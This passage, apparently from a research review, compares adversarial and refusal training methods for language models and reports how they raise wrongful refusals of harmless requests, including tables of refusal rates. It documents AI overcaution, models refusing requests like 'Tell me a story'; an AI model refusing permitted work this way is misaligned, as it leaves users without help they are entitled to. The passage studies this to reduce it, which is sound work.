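where $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a response. In the first part, $y$ is a refusal, so the model learns to make refusing more likely and the harmful answer less likely. In the second part, $y$ is a helpful answer to a harmless request. Without this part, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything, much as TRADES with a very large β can produce a constant classifier. CAT uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

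Latent adversarial training (LAT) is similar but perturbs the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes in later layers. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a variant called ReFAT, which removes the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that difference.

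All of these methods perturb only the harmful requests, whereas image classifiers usually train on perturbed images of every class. Perturbing only one class can cause wrongful refusals even without any flattening. As in the earlier example of two classes with unequal budgets, the best cut-off moves toward the class with the smaller budget, which here is the harmless requests. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one can then fall on the refusal side, while a typical harmless request is still far from the cut-off.

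### Refusals before and after adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models on 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased as commands like those in the harmful training data. CAT raised the refusal rate from 2.5% to 35% on Phi-3-Mini, but left it at zero on Gemma and Mistral-7B. A second method, which uses no harmless examples and instead penalizes departures from the original model, raised Phi-3-Mini's rate only to 10%.

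*MixAT* (2025) used the same 40 requests and the 250 XSTest lookalikes, so it is one of the clearest comparisons of near and far requests. The table gives refusal rates, converted from the paper's compliance rates. Training on rewritten text uses reworded harmful requests and does not change the embeddings.

| Model | Training | Plain requests refused, before → after | Lookalikes refused, before → after |
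|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 0% → 2.5% | 1.2% → 49.2% |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 0% → 35% | 2.0% → 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 0% → 7.5% | 0.8% → 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 0% → 7.5% | 1.2% → 58.0% |
| Llama3-8B | LAT, published model | 0% → 0% | 2.0% → 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LAT | 0% → 5% | 0.8% → 21.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewritten text | 0% → 2.5% | 1.2% → 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewritten text | 0% → 5% | 0.8% → 28.4% |

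Accuracy fell more on lookalikes in every row. However, refusals on XSTest vary a lot between training runs. *MixAT* trained Zephyr-7B three times with its method, which perturbs the embeddings of both original and rewritten harmful requests. The three resulting models refused 12%, 26% and 37% of the lookalikes.

The wording of the harmful examples may matter as much as the perturbation. In one run, *MixAT* perturbed the embeddings of rewritten requests only, leaving out the original short ones. That model refused just 6.4% of the lookalikes and still resisted most attacks. The rewritten requests may be less like the short XSTest questions, so the result is consistent with similar wording causing the refusals, though it comes from a single run.

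Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,000 ordinary requests and 50 lookalikes, which are harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones. On Llama3-8B, CAT raised refusals from 2% to 82% for lookalikes and from 1.1% to 15% for ordinary requests. The odds of a refusal grew about 220-fold for lookalikes and 16-fold for ordinary requests. The ratio between those factors is very uncertain because the model refused only one lookalike before training, but the whole 95% interval (about 1.6 to 130) is above 1. The odds also rose more for lookalikes than for ordinary requests in the other four models. Much of the apparent effect of closeness in the image experiments described earlier disappeared when measured in odds, but here it does not.

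Yu and colleagues found much smaller changes. On Llama3-8B, compliance with 100 XSTest requests was 97.2% before training, 96.6% after CAT and 97.6% after ReFAT. On Mistral-7B, it fell from 92.4% to 83.6% with CAT and to 88.4% with ReFAT. Their ReFAT training data included 150 other XSTest requests, which probably raised compliance. They also scored responses with classifiers designed to judge safety, which may have missed refusals. They report 98.0% compliance for a published LAT version of Llama3-8B, while *MixAT* reports 63.6% for what appears to be the same model.

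### Refusal training without an adversary

Ordinary refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, without perturbing them. It can still cause wrongful refusals, because harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases that the model may learn to treat as reasons to refuse. Xue and colleagues call these refusal triggers. They removed the harmful intent from each training request, kept the rest, and reworded the result in three steps to make it less like the original.

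After training that gave 80% of the weight to ordinary harmless examples, a version of Llama3 refused 71% of the harmless requests closest to the harmful originals, up from 3.6%, and 45% of the most distant ones, up from 2.0%. Refusals therefore rose by many more percentage points for the closest requests, even though no adversary was involved. The odds of refusal grew about 66-fold for the closest requests and 41-fold for the most distant, but the model refused so few requests before training that chance could explain this difference.

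Grammar can also affect whether a model refuses a request. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that perturbs text, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" In *MixAT*, the R2D2 model refused 70% of the plain requests and 66% of the lookalikes. Plain requests can therefore be close to harmful ones in a way that affects the model's response, even if a person sees no resemblance.

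Isolating the effect of the adversary requires comparing adversarial training with refusal training as well as with the untrained model. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 130 harmless OR-Bench requests that resemble harmful ones. The last column shows results for the paper's own form of latent adversarial training, before its correction step.

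| Model | Untrained | Refusal training | ReFAT | Yi and colleagues, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 10.0% | 18.6% | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 49.2% | 45.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 23.1% | 23.8% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.5% | 30.2% | 31.0% | – |

Llama3-8B was the only model on which ReFAT caused clearly more wrongful refusals than refusal training. Two versions of LAT had even higher wrongful refusal rates on that model, at 37.2% and 44.6%. Yi and colleagues' method had a rate at least 25 percentage points higher than refusal training on all three models with figures, even though its training data included 128 harmless OR-Bench requests.

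In Coalson and Hong's experiments, the five models wrongly refused an average of 8% of the harmless requests in XSTest before training, 41% after an extended form of refusal training, 39% after LAT and 54% after CAT. LAT caused no more wrongful refusals than refusal training and protected the models better, since attacks succeeded 2% of the time after LAT and 11% after refusal training. Together, the two comparisons suggest that perturbing the inputs often adds wrongful refusals, but that much of the increase comes from teaching the model to refuse at all.

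### Training on matched pairs

If the model has learned the wrong cues, training on harmless examples that contain those cues should help more than training on harmless examples in general. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training data with about 22,000 ordinary ones. The Llama3 model refused 17% of difficult OR-Bench requests before training, almost 100% after training with the ordinary examples, and 59% with the derived ones, which therefore avoided about half of the increase. On grade-school math problems, the derived examples reduced refusals from 96% to 1%. Protection was somewhat weaker, with compliance on one harmful test set rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

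*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower boundary, between requests for political manipulation, which a model should refuse, and factual questions about the same election, which it should answer. In one version, training Qwen3-8B only on refusals raised wrongful refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The researchers then wrote two variants of each harmful training request, a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They trained the model to refuse the harmful requests and to stay close to the original model's output on the harmless ones.

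Adding such pairs reduced the refusal rate on 1,539 new harmless counterparts from 32.9% to 4.2%. The refusal rate on the matching harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model answered about seven more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it failed to refuse. The training sets differed in other ways too, so the pairs may not account for the whole change.

Before standard refusal training, Lu and colleagues train the model to push the hidden states of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes apart in one layer. They report fewer wrongful refusals with little loss of safety. But this first stage trains on 250 lookalikes from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests, so the other four are better evidence.

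These three methods repair refusal training, and none of the experiments applies matched pairs to CAT or LAT. Coalson and Hong come closest, with a method that trains a model to keep refusing when parts of its internal refusal signal are missing. Its harmless examples include 200 XSTest lookalikes. On Gemma2-2B, raising the weight of the harmless examples from zero to its highest setting increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. This kind of training therefore doesn't have to cause large losses, at least on lookalikes similar to those in the training data.

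### Is this the same effect as in image classifiers?

The refusal counts resemble what the flattening hypothesis predicts, since requests near the other class are affected most. But they don't show how quickly $r$ changes between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart. López-Ávila and colleagues draw refusal as a smooth curve that extends past a sharp boundary onto nearby harmless requests. This is close to the hypothesis, but the curve is an illustration rather than a measurement.

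Some evidence supports the first link, that adversarial training flattens the loss around its training inputs. Xhonneux and colleagues found that changes to the embeddings no larger than the limit used in training had less effect on adversarially trained models than on the originals. They tested harmful requests, and did not measure the slope of the loss around similar harmless requests, or between the harmful and harmless ones.

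Yi and colleagues plotted hidden states and found that lookalikes sat among ordinary harmless requests before adversarial training, but between the harmless and harmful groups afterwards. This is the most direct evidence that training changes where a model places lookalikes, though two-dimensional plots can distort distances. A shift toward the harmful class explains the result at least as well as flattening does.

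Yi and colleagues add a correction step that, when the model is in use, moves the hidden states of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones back toward the harmless group. The step cut wrongful refusals by 15 to 38 points across three models, so the altered placement of these hidden states probably contributes to the refusals. On Mistral-7B, however, it also raised the success rate of one strong attack from 10.7% to 26.4%.

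Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that harmful and ordinary harmless requests looked less separate in Llama-2-7B after latent adversarial training. The differences between them also became more uniform, with two directions accounting for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model. The study did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones or count wrongful refusals, so the change in separation can't be linked to errors.

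Lu and colleagues used a different measure of closeness. They estimated how much a training step on one request changes the model's output on another. Harmful requests had a high influence on the harmless requests that resemble them throughout refusal training. This explains how a model that learns to refuse one request can also start refusing a similar one. The explanation doesn't require an adversary or a flat loss surface.
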